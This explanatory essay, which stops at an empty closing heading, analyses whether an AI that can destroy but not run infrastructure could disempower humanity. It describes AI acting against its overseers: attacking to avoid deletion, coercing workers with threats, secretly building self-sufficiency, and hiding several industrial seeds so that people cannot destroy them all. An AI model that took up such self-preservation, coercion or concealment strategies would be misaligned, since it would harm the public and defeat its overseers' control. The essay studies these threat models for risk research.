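# Whether an AI that can destroy but not run the world's systems could disempower humanity

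## What it means to be able to destroy but not to run

Some AI risk researchers worry that AI systems could one day defeat humanity, by killing people or by permanently taking away their control over their own affairs. An AI that could win such a conflict might not be able to keep operating without people afterwards, and the two abilities may arrive years apart. An AI with destroy-only capability could disable a society's systems or kill people on a large scale, but could not run or replace those systems or do those people's work. Writers disagree about whether such an AI could disempower humanity or could only cause a catastrophe from which it gains nothing.

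A regional power grid shows the difference between the two abilities. To switch it off, an attacker has to stop enough of the equipment at one moment. To keep it supplying power for a year, people have to keep fuel arriving, match supply to demand from minute to minute, send crews out after storms, and replace transformers that burn out, which a factory has to make. Customers have to pay, or the fuel suppliers and crews stop coming. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-run effects of AI, points out that AI systems depend on such a grid, where people run the power plants, countless parts can break, and somebody has to manufacture the replacements. The plants, machines, skills and labour that supply power, chips, repairs and other goods make up a society's productive capacity.

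### Why destroying is usually easier

The imbalance is an old observation. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould, in *The Great Asymmetry*, an essay for the journal *Science*, attributed it to complexity itself: a structure that took centuries to build can come apart in moments. Engineers have a more exact version, for systems that need every one of their parts. GlobalSpec's *Reliability Engineering Handbook, Volume 2* describes the units of such a system as being "in series": the system fails when any one unit fails, and succeeds only if all of them do. If the parts fail independently of one another, the chance that the whole works is the product of the chances that each part works:

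R = R₁ × R₂ × … × Rₙ

A reliability handbook on the website of NAVSEA, the US Navy's ship-engineering command, traces the formula to the German V-1 missile team of the Second World War. Engineers sometimes call it Lusser's law, after Robert Lusser, a pioneer of reliability engineering.

If a system has 100 necessary parts, and each independently has a 99% chance of working all year, the chance that they all do is 0.99^100, or about 37%. To raise that to 99%, the operator would have to make each part about 99.99% reliable, cutting its failure rate a hundredfold. An attacker's task is easier, because they only have to make one part fail and can choose which.

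Few real systems are this fragile, because their builders know the formula and design around it, for example by adding spare capacity. *ETL 1110-2-560* (2001), a technical letter from the US Army Corps of Engineers, explains that a parallel system fails only when all its components fail. If each of the 100 parts has a twin that can take over, a given pair fails only once in 10,000 years of service, and the whole system gets through the year 99% of the time instead of 37%. The calculation still assumes that the twins fail independently, as they mostly do in accidents. Redundancy gives less protection against a deliberate attacker, who can target both twins at once, and a single flaw may stop both if they run the same faulty software.

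Repair matters at least as much. Suppose that each of the 100 parts breaks about once a year. If crews mend every break within a day, all the parts are working together about 76% of the time. If each repair takes ten days, because crews are slower or spares are further away, the figure drops to about 7%. Repair is part of running a system, and it draws on the productive capacity around the damage. A grid that fails inside a functioning country is much easier to repair than one that fails along with its suppliers, roads and telephones, so the destroyer's advantage grows with the share of society that fails at the same time.

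Dispersing the targets can reverse the attacker's advantage. An attacker who wants to eliminate 100 separate targets, with a 99% chance of success against each, eliminates all of them only about 37% of the time, because a single failure is enough to defeat the plan. As before, this calculation assumes that each attempt succeeds or fails independently. It is less reassuring for a harm that spreads from place to place without further effort by the attacker.

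### Four outcomes, four answers

Whether the ability to destroy is enough depends on the outcome, and the literature often groups several outcomes under one name. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) uses the phrase "AGI takeover catastrophe" for a takeover by artificial general intelligence (a hypothetical AI that surpasses people at virtually every intellectual task). The term covers humanity's loss of control over its future, the loss of people's capacity to lead flourishing lives, and human extinction. Grouping these outcomes is reasonable in a paper about whether such an AI would be dangerous, but it obscures the answer for an AI that can only destroy, because that AI might be able to cause some of them and not others.

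Collapse is the breakdown of industrial society with survivors. It requires the least from an attacker, who has to cause damage faster than people can repair it across enough of the world but doesn't need anything to work afterwards. An AI that can only destroy has the right kind of ability for this, though it may not be able to do it on a large enough scale. People can also recover from a collapse. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) reserves "irreversible" for cases in which people permanently lose the capacity to preserve or restore a viable civilisation, and a recovery need not reproduce today's institutions or technologies. By that definition, if the world lost its grids and rebuilt something different over two centuries, the disaster would be enormous but not irreversible.

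Extinction means that no human remains alive. It also doesn't require the AI to run anything afterwards, but Sienicki and Sienicki insist that it needs a separate argument because populations live far apart and in different circumstances, and some could adapt. Anyone proposing an extinction scenario therefore has to explain why survival would fail everywhere. If the AI's first attack left survivors, killing them could take months or years of further operations. The AI would need electricity and working machines throughout that time, which is a further difficulty if it cannot run the systems that provide them.

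Disempowerment is a lasting loss of humanity's collective ability to steer its own future, with or without extinction. The best-known account is Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith worries that nearly all humans could permanently and collectively lose power, whether to one AI system or to many competing ones. He compares this to the position of chimpanzees, who have no say in how the world is run even though no single person or institution rules it.

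Carlsmith also separates this danger from ordinary technological damage. A power-seeking AI would try to spread and to resist the people cleaning up after it, while radioactive contamination is hard to clean up but does not try to do either. An AI that wrecked the grid and lost its own electricity would leave only passive damage, and survivors would have no opponent as they tried to recover. An AI that stayed switched on and could strike again might keep people from recovering even if it never learned to run a power station.

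*AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales, 2024) divides disempowerment into three forms, and destruction would cause some more readily than others. Incapacitation is the loss of people's capacity to build decent lives, including their access to food and shelter. Widespread destruction would cause it almost at once. Domination is illegitimate power over people, the ability to make them do what they otherwise would not, so the AI must still exist to give orders. Disenfranchisement is humanity's loss of influence over the shape of civilisation. Bales describes it both as humans lacking that influence and as AI systems having the key role instead. The two descriptions usually amount to the same thing, but after a ruinous attack that the AI did not survive, the first could be true and the second false. Bales sets extinction aside as a topic, though he grants that it would plausibly disenfranchise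 humanity.

How bad each form would be is a separate question. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, a critique of the case for expecting AI to seek power, mentions that one way a sceptic could resist that case is to distinguish between notions of disempowerment and doubt that the most problematic ones will come about. Five years of incapacitation would be terrible, but it would not be a permanent loss of the future.

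Takeover, the most demanding of the four outcomes, is disempowerment in which AI systems end up holding the power that people lost. Bales, borrowing from Carlsmith, defines power roughly as whatever helps many kinds of agent pursue many kinds of goal, such as money or useful technology. A power grid that no longer works helps no one, so destruction alone cannot amount to takeover. The AI would also have to rebuild, or get people to run things on its behalf. Bales argues that one party can gain the capacity to act without another losing any. People can also lose that capacity without an AI gaining it. A catastrophe that destroys human power and leaves no AI able to use what remains is ruin without a winner. AI Impacts notes that "both sides could lose" in a conflict between people and AI.

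### Machines, people and threats

The prospects of a destroy-only AI also depend on what it destroys. If it attacks machines, it damages systems it needs to keep running. Data centres draw electricity from the same grids as hospitals and water pumps, and their replacement chips come through the same ports as other goods. An AI might try to spare the equipment that serves it, but the more of the surrounding economy it wrecks, the harder that equipment becomes to supply.

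If an AI killed everyone, the machines would at first remain standing, but nobody would be left to tend them. In Cotra and Lee, *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a published conversation with the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, the journalist Timothy B. Lee imagines that every employee of the semiconductor industry disappears while the machines and textbooks remain. Lee thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to get the chip plants running again, because so much of the work depends on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that workers have not written down, such as which settings a particular machine needs and what goes wrong without them. An AI that had killed everyone would face a harder restart, because it would not have the billions of people who are still there to help in Lee's example.

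If an AI only threatens destruction, the machines and the people who run them stay in place. It could then coerce those people into operating productive capacity that it could not operate itself, as long as they believed it would carry out its threats. Carlsmith lists destructive capacity among the possible routes to power and remarks that threats could serve an AI's other ends. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, suggest that an AI far more intelligent than people could seek bargaining leverage by hacking into critical systems. Bales allows for an AI much like one that can destroy but not run the world's systems, strong enough in some respects to seize power but weak enough in others to benefit from human labour. Coercion is also risky for the AI, because the workers it depends on for electricity could cut off its supply.

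Over time, each of these cases can lead to another. An attack on machines also harms people, because water and food supplies falter without power. Equipment wears out without people to maintain it, so an attack on people also disables machines, though more slowly. If a threat fails, the AI must either back down or do the damage.

### The four positions

The online essay *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* avoids this difficulty by describing an AI that takes over a country and builds robotic infrastructure before it kills anyone. By the time it attacked, that AI would be able to do more than destroy. The dispute is about an AI that attacks before it has built such infrastructure, and people have taken four positions on it.

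- An AI that destroyed the people and industries that keep it running would destroy itself, so it could not win this way.
- An AI could destroy first and rebuild afterwards, if enough machinery outlasted the people for it to regrow an industry.
- An AI would not need to destroy much at all, because people who believed its threats would keep the economy going on its terms.
- Humanity can lose its future even if the AI gains nothing, because a ruin from which people never recover disempowers them whether or not anyone wins.

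These positions disagree on three questions of fact. The first is how much lasting damage attacks on infrastructure can do once people start repairing it. The threats in the third position are only as frightening as that damage. The second question is how long the machines an AI depends on could keep working without people to maintain them, and how soon there might be self-sufficient AI, which could maintain itself and grow if every human died. Cotra (2026), in *Self-sufficient AI*, considers such AI plausible within five to ten years. The first two positions rest on opposite answers to this second question. The third question is whether enough people would survive a catastrophe of this size to rebuild an industrial society. If they would, the fourth position describes a terrible century rather than the end of human control over the future.

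## The view that an AI would destroy itself by destroying its human support

The hope that machines will spare people because they need them is older than computers. In 1863 Samuel Butler supposed that machines would treat people kindly because they would depend on people to exist. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) quotes him at the start. *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself*, a blog post published by AI Impacts in spring 2023, makes a less sentimental version of the argument. "TAI" stands for transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to remake society.

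The post responds to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher who wrote in 2022 that losing a conflict with a powerful enough AI would be at least as deadly as everyone alive dying at once. AI Impacts replies that the AI would probably lose as well, because it would have killed the people who supply its electricity and replacement chips. The most advanced chips come from a supply chain in which only a few organisations, scattered across the world, can carry out each step. An AI with long-term goals has to survive to pursue them, so it would risk everything it cared about if it killed these people before it could do their work.

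A destroy-only AI by definition cannot do the work that humans do to support it, so the argument applies fully to it. The argument gives such an AI a reason not to attack, but doesn't show that the AI would be unable to.

### The objections that AI Impacts considers

AI Impacts grants that the AI might work out for itself how to run a grid and make chips, but thinks the AI could only be confident of this after trying every task in practice. Robots with hands as good as human ones would greatly reduce the risk to the AI but not remove it, because the work also takes skills that even people with good hands have to learn.

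The strength of this reply depends on what the AI expects to happen if it doesn't attack. Suppose it gives itself a 30% chance of surviving after killing everyone. If it sees an 80% chance of achieving its goals by cooperating, an attack would be foolish. But if it has learned that its developer will delete it next month, and it sees no other way to prevent that, a 30% chance is better than almost none. AI Impacts treats an attack as an unacceptable risk to the AI's future, but this is persuasive only if the AI expects to survive if it doesn't attack.

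The next objection is that the AI could first practise supporting itself without humans. AI Impacts agrees that it could, but expects people to notice. People would find it hard to tell whether a superintelligent AI was lying about its goals, but much easier to tell whether it was making semiconductors or maintaining its own power grid. They might even ask an AI to show that it could rebuild itself, for instance by designing von Neumann probes, which are spacecraft that make copies of themselves, but AI Impacts regards that as an obviously dangerous request.

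However, people may notice the practice and welcome it. In her conversation with Lee, Cotra predicts that companies will train AI systems to do chip workers' jobs because it would be profitable, especially while chip plants cannot keep up with demand. An AI could then learn the skills openly, on its owners' instructions, whereas the reply from AI Impacts is strongest against an AI that has to practise in secret.

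One objection is that the AI could instead enslave the skilled workers, or persuade them to help until it had learned their skills. AI Impacts replies that it would need the cooperation of all the relevant people, who live in many countries and probably differ in their politics. That is much harder than winning over a small group of the AI's own choosing. Keeping the workers alive also changes the scenario from killing everyone to coercion, which is the basis of the third position.

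Finally, an AI might not care whether it survived. AI Impacts accepts that its argument does not apply to an AI without long-term goals, but points out that such an AI would also have less reason to seize resources or kill everyone. It does not rule out that such an AI might do so anyway, since some people kill others and then themselves.

A reader who commented on the AI Impacts post objected to its whole approach. The reader agreed that a power-seeking AI would need people for more than zero days, but thought the interesting question was how many. The reader found the post unhelpful on that question because it doesn't cover solutions from the AI's side, and so leaves out obvious ways to ease the difficulties it describes. The reader suggested starting by imagining a person with the kind of influence that people might give an AI within a decade or two, such as the chief financial officer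 of a medium-sized technology company, and asking what that person could do to help an AI keep running without people.

The criticism is fair. A finance chief could approve larger stocks of spare parts or more automated maintenance, and would have ordinary business reasons for both. Neither would make an AI self-sufficient, but each would give it more time to learn what it did not yet know. The AI Impacts argument is strongest when an unprepared AI attacks today's economy, and it weakens with each preparation the AI makes.

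Blair Fix takes the argument further on his blog, Economics from the Top Down. He argues that machines lack the competence that matters in evolution, which is the ability to survive and reproduce, and that only eons of evolution are known to produce it. Without a body that can sustain and copy itself, he concludes, AI poses an existential risk of "precisely zero", and at worst people would have to unplug a rogue program. But an AI doesn't need to outlive its victims to kill them, so its dependence on people cannot bring the risk to zero. Fix's comparison of machines with living cells also makes survival seem harder than it is, because an AI with enough factories and robots could replace its broken parts without a body that heals.

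### Olson's settled bandit

Thompson (2026), an economist at the University of Mississippi, suggests in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* that an AI might hold back because it would lose income by taking everything people have. This differs from the question AI Impacts considers, which is whether an AI could survive without people. Thompson's central idea comes from Olson (1993), whose *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* offers a theory of why people with the power to plunder sometimes govern instead.

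Roving bandits take what they find and move on. Their victims learn to produce little that anyone could steal, so even the bandits end up poor. A bandit who settles in one territory and keeps other thieves out can do better by taking a regular share, because people who keep part of what they make have a reason to make more. Olson got the idea while reading about Feng Yu-hsiang, a Chinese warlord of the 1920s. Feng taxed his subjects heavily, yet most of them apparently preferred him to the roving bandits he suppressed.

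Olson says a settled bandit has an "encompassing interest" in his territory, meaning he gains when it prospers and loses when it declines. He compares this ruler to a rancher who protects and waters his cattle. The ruler still acts in his own interest, and raises taxes until any further increase would shrink the economy enough to reduce his revenue.

### Thompson's model

Thompson applies this reasoning to a superintelligent AI that gives no weight to human welfare. In his example, the AI wants to make paperclips and can either buy or steal the zinc it needs from people. If it steals, people can accept the theft, or they can recover the zinc and punish the AI, for example with fines or limits on its electricity. These choices give the benchmark game three possible results.

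| Result | AI's payoff | People's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| The AI trades | Eₐ | Eₕ |
| The AI steals and people do nothing | Sₐ | −Hₕ |
| The AI steals and people punish it | −Pₐ | −Cₕ |

The AI does best by stealing unpunished, less well by trading, and worst by stealing and being punished (Sₐ > Eₐ > −Pₐ). People always prefer trade. Thompson solves the game by starting with people's decision after a theft. If the theft harms them more than punishing the AI would (Hₕ > Cₕ), they will punish it, and an AI that foresees this will trade. If punishing the AI would harm them more, the threat of punishment isn't credible, so they will put up with the theft, and an AI that foresees this will steal.

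Thompson then makes the AI too strong for anyone to punish, and looks for other restraints in three successively worse situations.

**Rival AIs.** Several equally strong AIs each control an area, and people can move their production from one to another. The local AI can now also "skim", taking little enough that people stay. If it takes everything, people move some of their production away for good, and its later income falls. Let Tₐ be its yearly income from skimming, and sₐ its yearly income after people have fled. Let δ be its discount factor, the value it puts on next year's income as a fraction of this year's. The AI will skim if

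δ(Sₐ − sₐ) ≥ Sₐ − Tₐ

The left side is the discounted income it would lose by driving people away, and the right side is what it would gain at once by taking everything.

If a single AI dominates, people have nowhere else to go, but the AI still depends on what they produce. If it takes everything this year, they have little reason to produce much next year. The same inequality applies, except that Tₐ is now a tax that leaves people enough to make work worthwhile. Such an AI is Olson's settled bandit, and Thompson describes the result as rule by a "rational autocrat".

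An AI may have only one chance to take what people produce, and so no lasting stake in it, perhaps because many others have claims on the same output. It would steal any surplus it found, so people produce only what they need to live on. They don't have to organise to do this, since nobody has a reason to produce a surplus they expect to lose. If the AI wants more, it has to pay for goods before they are produced. Thompson finds that it will do so if it is patient enough to wait for delivery, and will otherwise leave people alone at subsistence level.

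Thompson concludes from these cases that the worst outcome occurs only if people cannot credibly punish the AI, they cannot escape it, and it cares little about the future. He considers the last condition unlikely because a digital mind has no natural lifespan and people or the AI itself can back it up. He also warns that giving an AI only short-term goals to make it safer could backfire, because a powerful AI with a short horizon has more reason to plunder.

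The three conditions are less independent than they seem. In the case with rival AIs, an impatient AI takes everything in the first year, and people flee only afterwards. They can recover if they lose only a year's zinc, but not if a first strike kills them. Being able to leave also does little to protect people from a harm that spreads across borders.

The model leaves out two motives that matter for a destroy-only AI: fear of people and the desire to make them work by threatening them. Thompson assumes his AI is too strong to punish, so it gains nothing by removing people as a threat, but a destroy-only AI still gets its electricity from people who could cut it off. In the case where people hold back production, Thompson lets the AI steal from them, trade with them or ignore them, but not punish them for refusing to produce.

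The model gives some reason to think that humanity would survive, but much less to think that it would stay in control. Thompson says his reasoning about the dominant AI also covers enslavement, since a patient slave-owner would feed and educate people if that made them produce more. In the terms used here, an AI that rules humanity and lives on its taxes has achieved a takeover.

### An illustrative example of tribute

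Some invented numbers show how patient the AI would have to be. Suppose it can seize everything people have, which is worth 100 to it once and leaves nothing to take later. Alternatively, it can collect tribute worth 40 a year, starting now. The total value of the tribute is

40 + 40δ + 40δ² + … = 40 / (1 − δ)

This equals 100 when δ is 0.6, so tribute is at least as good as seizure for an AI that values next year's income at 60% or more of this year's. The tribute is worth 400 to an AI that values next year's income at 90% of this year's, but only 80 to one that values it at 50%. The 60% threshold is low, since a person who is just willing to lend money for a year at 10% interest values next year's income at about 91% of this year's.

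Unlike the theft in the example, destruction usually doesn't bring the attacker anything. An AI that wrecked a power grid would have no more zinc than before, so even an impatient AI would prefer tribute if it only wanted income. It would need another reason to attack, such as stopping people from shutting it down.

### What the restraint depends on

An AI that cares about the distant future as much as the present might still act impatiently if it doubts that it will survive to receive later tribute. Suppose it sees a 50% chance each year that its developer will replace it with a model that has different goals. Next year's tribute is then worth half as much to it as the same tribute today, so in the example it would seize everything. Such a fear would be plausible, since Lo and Zhao estimate that the cycle of training and deploying an AI model takes roughly three months to a year.

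Olson saw the same problem with human rulers. An autocrat who cares only about the coming year gains by confiscating any asset worth more than the tax it would yield that year, and one with no stake in the future behaves like a roving bandit. Promises do not solve the problem, because nobody can force an absolute ruler to keep them. In *Are stationary bandits better?* (Marginal Revolution, 2006), the economist Tyler Cowen doubts that even secure rulers behave as the theory predicts. He objects that Olson treats them much like profit-maximisers, and offers Stalin and Mao as counterexamples. An AI might pursue its goals more consistently than they did, but that would help people only if its goals gave it a use for what people produce.

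Dependence on humans would also deter an AI only if the AI knew it was dependent. AI Impacts argues that an AI could not be sure of its industrial skills without testing them, and would therefore be cautious. But an overconfident AI might attack in the false belief that it could run industry without people, and discover its mistake only when the first important machine broke down. Its dependence would then ruin it without having prevented the attack.

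Lo and Zhao model a kind of restraint that needs no foresight. Families of AI systems compete to multiply, and a shared failure occasionally hits every copy in a family at once. People help to restore the copies afterwards, and may favour those that have been useful to them. Helping people slows a family's growth in normal times but can improve its recovery after a failure, so natural selection can favour helping even if no AI reasons about human welfare. Dependence on people has this effect only if they are good at rewarding the helpful systems. If they restore all AIs alike, a family that gives nothing back recovers just as well, and selection does not favour helping.

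The insurance also loses its value as AI systems learn to restore themselves. Let p be the chance of a shared failure in each generation of AI, and c the share of its resources that a system gives up when it helps people. Even if people reward helpfulness perfectly, selection favours none once the AIs' own capacity for restoration, as a fraction of people's, reaches

p / ((1 − p)c)

With a 2% chance of failure and a 10% cost, the AIs would lose their incentive to help people once they could do about a fifth as much of the restoring as people do, long before they could manage alone. The numbers are illustrative and the model describes gradual competition, so it cannot predict when an AI might attack. But it casts doubt on the assumption that people are safe for as long as AI needs them at all. Lo and Zhao do find that complete dependence gives people some protection. If AIs cannot restore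 themselves, a shrinking human population weakens them too, and under the model's assumptions they never drive humanity to extinction.

Thompson's inequality also shows the effect of replacing people. Suppose the AI in the tribute example could seize everything, get rid of the people, and have its machines use the people's land and equipment to produce something each year. The more the machines could produce, the more patient the AI would have to be to prefer tribute.

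| Yearly output without people | Lowest value of next year's income at which tribute is as good |
|---|---|
| 0 | 60% |
| 20 | 75% |
| 30 | 86% |
| 40 | 100% |

Once the machines could match the tribute of 40, an AI that discounted the future at all would prefer to seize everything. In defence, Thompson argues that even an AI better than people at every job might leave some work to them, because its computing power would have more valuable uses. That holds only while keeping people takes less land and power than machines would need to do the same work. Thompson suggests that people could pay an AI that needs no human inputs to limit the harm it does them, but people have less to pay with as an AI needs less from them.

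An AI might also stop needing most people well before it stopped needing all of them. Cotra suggests that thousands of people might be enough to support a largely automated AI civilisation, with the AI directing them through earpieces. Lee thinks it would take tens of millions, or about 1% of the people now alive, because mines, cables and other equipment that needs human hands are spread all over the world. Such an AI would have a reason to protect its workers and the people who fed and housed them, but that reason would not apply to everyone else.

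Butler compared the machines' dependence on people to people's dependence on animals, but one reply to the online post *the ai apocalypse myth* points out that this dependence has led people to keep enormous numbers of animals as livestock. In the reply's scenario, the AI kills everyone only once its robots can maintain it and build more robots. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) similarly argues that people might strike a mutually beneficial deal with a useful AI that wanted to preserve itself but could not yet disempower them, and that the deal would probably last only until it could.

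## The view that an AI could destroy first and rebuild afterwards

AI Impacts argues that an attack on humanity would probably doom the AI as well, because it could not do the work of the people it killed. Some people who worry about AI think it would not need to do all of that work, since the economy would no longer have to feed and supply billions of people. In their view, the AI would only have to survive the loss of the current economy and build a simpler one from what was left.

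### Starting from salvage

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, defended this view in the comments on his essay *Foom & Doom 1* (2025). The essay discusses scenarios in which a small team's AI goes from unimpressive to superintelligent within days, weeks or months, using very little computing power. A reader objected that even this AI would depend on human industry, because its chips and robots would stop working within weeks or months if modern civilisation disappeared.

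Byrnes replied with a thought experiment in which everyone on Earth dies at the same moment and one AI remains. The AI is about as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann and runs on a chip connected to a solar panel. It remotely operates two robots, which search nearby buildings for more chips and panels. Each chip they bring back can run another copy of the AI. The robots also build more robots from salvaged parts and repair each other. Byrnes expects every house on the street to contain decent chips, and large data centres to hold hundreds of millions more. The robots could be crude, since students have built fingerless ones for about $20,000 that can vacuum, make coffee and cook a meal under remote control.

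Byrnes accepts that the copies would need a long time to run a semiconductor supply chain by themselves. But he says solar panels work for 30 years and chips reportedly last for decades, especially if the AI keeps them cool and free of dust. In his scenario nobody is left to interfere, so the AI does not need to hurry.

He also thinks that a minimal chip industry could be far simpler than today's, which people have optimised for cost. The most advanced plants print circuit patterns with extreme ultraviolet light, using machines that are very hard to build. A beam of electrons can draw finer patterns, and Byrnes considers electron-beam machines vastly easier to make. They are very slow, and no company would fill square kilometres of warehouses with millions of them to make up for this, but an AI with no competitors might.

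Using electron-beam machines would replace one machine that is very difficult to build with an enormous number of easier ones, which somebody would have to build, power and repair. The AI would also need extremely pure silicon and equipment to lay down and etch each layer, because printing the pattern is only one step in making a chip. A handful of electron-beam machines could make a few chips, perhaps enough to replace failed ones in a small group of robots. To expand much beyond that, the AI would first need a large workforce to build warehouses of these machines.

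The plan also depends on how much computing power a capable mind needs. Byrnes imagines an AI that needs about one chip to match a person, in which case 100 million salvaged chips could run 100 million workers. If controlling one robot well took 10,000 chips, the same number would run only 10,000 robots, and the AI might run out of usable chips long before it learned to make more.

### What the critics conceded

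The reader who had objected to Byrnes's essay predicted that the power would fail first, with grids collapsing within days and the AI losing electricity after two weeks at most. Byrnes answered that he had given his AI solar panels so that it wouldn't need a grid. He admitted that home panels in his area shut themselves off when the grid goes down, but he thought a resourceful electrical engineer could get round this with car batteries, wires and the electronics already attached to the panels. The reader then said they had missed this assumption, and agreed that if the AI was off the grid, it could rebuild supply chains "painfully and slowly", and a hostile AI would threaten humanity's existence.

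The concession leaves open how fast the recovery would be. Earlier in the exchange, the same reader had guessed that AIs that had not automated the economy first would need at least 300 to 3,000 years to establish lasting robot production, because they would have little computing power and people have already used up the most accessible resources. If the salvaged panels and chips last only decades, Byrnes's AI would have to start making replacements much sooner than that, and Byrnes and the reader never settled whether it could.

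In a similar exchange elsewhere online, one person claimed that killing everyone would be suicide for an AI because the electricity would soon fail. Another replied that solar panels would keep working without attention, and that dams and nuclear power stations could run by themselves for weeks or months. They added that the AI could prepare by storing energy, shutting down parts of the grid in an orderly way, or running in a data centre with its own power station. It would need only one working site to rebuild from. They compared the strategy to chemotherapy, an option that nobody would choose first.

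The person who had made the original claim accepted much of this, including that the AI might last for months. They said they had been arguing against stories in which an AI with no means of maintaining itself kills people. They thought it would need at least something like a data centre, a power plant, a robot factory and a few dozen robots as capable as people. They also doubted that, if they were uploaded to a computer and given any 10,000 existing robots, they could easily last more than a few years and eventually make new chips. The other person replied that "eventually" could mean centuries, because the AI would inherit a planet full of working hardware.

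Someone else in the discussion suggested that better software would let the AI go a long time without making chips. If it kept finding ways to do the same thinking with less computing power, a shrinking stock of hardware might be enough until its technology was far more advanced. Another participant replied that the AI would still need enough robots to run chip plants and their suppliers of ultra-pure water and silicon, unless it could invent self-replicating nanotechnology (microscopic machines that copy themselves). They added that anyone relying on that invention should say so.

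### Shulman's industrial seed

Carl Shulman, who studies the risks of advanced AI, has described a more deliberate way to rebuild. In *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel suggested to him that conquerors usually spare a population because much of a territory's value lies in its people, and that an AI might have no such reason. Shulman replied that the fear of mutual destruction might also restrain an AI less than it restrains governments. Nuclear powers avoid attacking each other because each could still destroy the other in return. But training constantly creates and deletes copies of an AI, so Shulman thinks the resulting goals may give little weight to any one copy's survival. An AI with such goals could accept losing most of its copies if a few survived with the means to rebuild.

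Those means are an industrial seed, a small set of machines that can regrow an industry because it makes more parts than it loses to wear. Shulman imagines remote facilities with enough equipment to "build the tools to build the tools". Without a seed, an AI that wrecked the world's factories would not survive either. With one, it would still lose the human workers who might have built robots for it, but only until the seed had grown enough to replace them. Shulman concludes that nothing would then stop the AI from destroying as much as it could outside its seeds.

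That goes a little too far, because the AI might still gain more by trading or waiting, and people might find the seed and destroy it. Several hidden seeds would be harder to eliminate. If people had an independent 90% chance of destroying each of ten seeds, they would destroy all ten only about 35% of the time.

Shulman also names the idea's main weakness, which is that the seed would have to be "very large with our current technology" because industries such as chipmaking have such long supply chains. A seed that large would be hard to hide and would probably need people to help build it. A compact seed would need more advanced technology that the AI would have to develop and test, perhaps a distant descendant of the 3D printer that could make nearly all the parts, though less well than specialised factories. Either way, the AI would have to do a great deal of productive work before it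 attacked.

### When a robot population grows

A seed grows only if it builds machines faster than it loses them. Zaccone, Tunstall and Ausubel (2026), in *When will androids outnumber humans?*, put this condition into a formula. They treat humanoid robots as a population, and separate the robots that human industry builds from those that other robots help to build. For robots that build robots, they define a number P:

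P = (r / δ) × e^(Ka)

Here r is the basic rate at which each robot adds new ones, δ is the rate at which robots wear out or retire, a is the size of the population, and K measures how output per robot changes as the population grows. The population grows by itself if P is above 1 and shrinks if P is below 1. When output per robot stays constant, K is zero and growth requires r to exceed δ.

Much depends on the loss rate, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an AI starts with 1,000 robots, and each adds 0.5 new ones a year.

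| Share of robots lost each year | P | Robots after 10 years | Robots after 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.67 | about 6,200 | about 237,000 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 0.6 | 0.83 | about 350 | about 42 |

An AI could therefore recover or die out depending on how well its robots repair one another. Lee gives the example (in Cotra and Lee) of a robot that works for a week before a motor in its elbow wears out and it has to go back to the factory. If no robot could replace the motor, the AI would need 52 new robots a year to keep one working. If another robot could fit a spare in an afternoon, the breakdown would hardly matter, at least until the spares ran out.

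Robots made from scrap might be especially unreliable. Zaccone and colleagues compare the frequent failures of early machines to high infant mortality, and expect better designs and maintenance to reduce them over time. For an AI working with salvaged car parts, failures might instead increase at first, if each generation of robots were clumsier than the one that built it. Its robots would then build less and break more often, and both would lower P.

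Whether the seed grows can also depend on its size. Each robot might produce more in a larger population, because some could specialise in motors and others in wiring. Suppose that in the case with a loss rate of 0.6, every additional 1,000 robots raised output per robot by a further 10%. A population of more than about 2,900 robots would then grow, while a smaller one would shrink. This may be partly why Shulman expects a seed built with present technology to be so large.

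### What the example omits

The example includes the number of robots but not the chips that control them. If each robot needed one chip, 237,000 robots would use only a tiny part of the world's salvageable chips, and the difficulty would be the chips' age. If each needed 10,000, the robots would need about 2.4 billion chips, probably more than the AI could find. Building robots faster would not remove either limit until the AI could also make chips.

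Other scarce parts cause the same problem on a smaller scale. If a robot needs a certain magnet or bearing, robot production can grow no faster than the supply of that part. Salvaged parts make early growth look more sustainable than it is. Zaccone and colleagues warn that their single production rate does not distinguish between mining, energy, components, chips, assembly, software and logistics. A high overall rate would therefore not show that robots had completed the several linked production chains needed for full industrial autonomy.

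Accidents are most likely to wipe out a robot population while it is small. Suppose each robot builds new robots at an average rate of 0.5 a year and has a failure rate of 0.3 a year, with both happening at random. A population that starts with n robots then has a (0.3/0.5)ⁿ chance of eventually dying out. For the two robots in Byrnes's thought experiment, that chance is 36%, even though P is well above 1. For ten robots it is 0.6%, and for 1,000 it is practically zero. This calculation assumes that robots fail independently. A flood at the only workshop or a fault in their shared software could still wipe out a much larger population.

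### Turchin's case for building first

In *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*, Alexey Turchin argues that an AI would have to build robotic infrastructure before attacking. He says nanotechnology is useful in stories of AI takeover because an AI could build it secretly and within weeks, run it without people, use it to kill everyone at once, and gain far more computing power from it than from chips. Ordinary robots have few of these advantages. People could see the AI building them and attack before it finished. Until the AI could replace people, it would also be vulnerable to them, because it needs a constant supply of electricity and they can survive without one.

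Turchin therefore imagines an AI that secretly controls one country and has robots build more robots there for about a year. The main difficulty would be building chip plants. This industry would have to become comparable in size to the world economy and include hidden data centres that could survive retaliation. He expects much of the industry to be underground for secrecy and protection, which rules out solar power. Turchin writes that an AI without such infrastructure could still kill everybody, but that it would also kill itself.

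Turchin and Byrnes disagree less than they appear to, because they start from different situations. Most of Turchin's requirements exist because the AI must defeat living people and rival AIs. Byrnes's thought experiment begins after everyone has died, so the AI doesn't need secrecy or speed and can cover the ground with solar panels. It would then need an industry far smaller than the world economy, which is the size Turchin calls for. But Byrnes told his critic that the sudden death of everyone was a simplification, and not necessarily realistic. Any survivors could smash the panels or take the chips, and an AI with a few hundred robots might have to defend this equipment while it was still struggling to replace it.

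### How much productive ability the argument assumes

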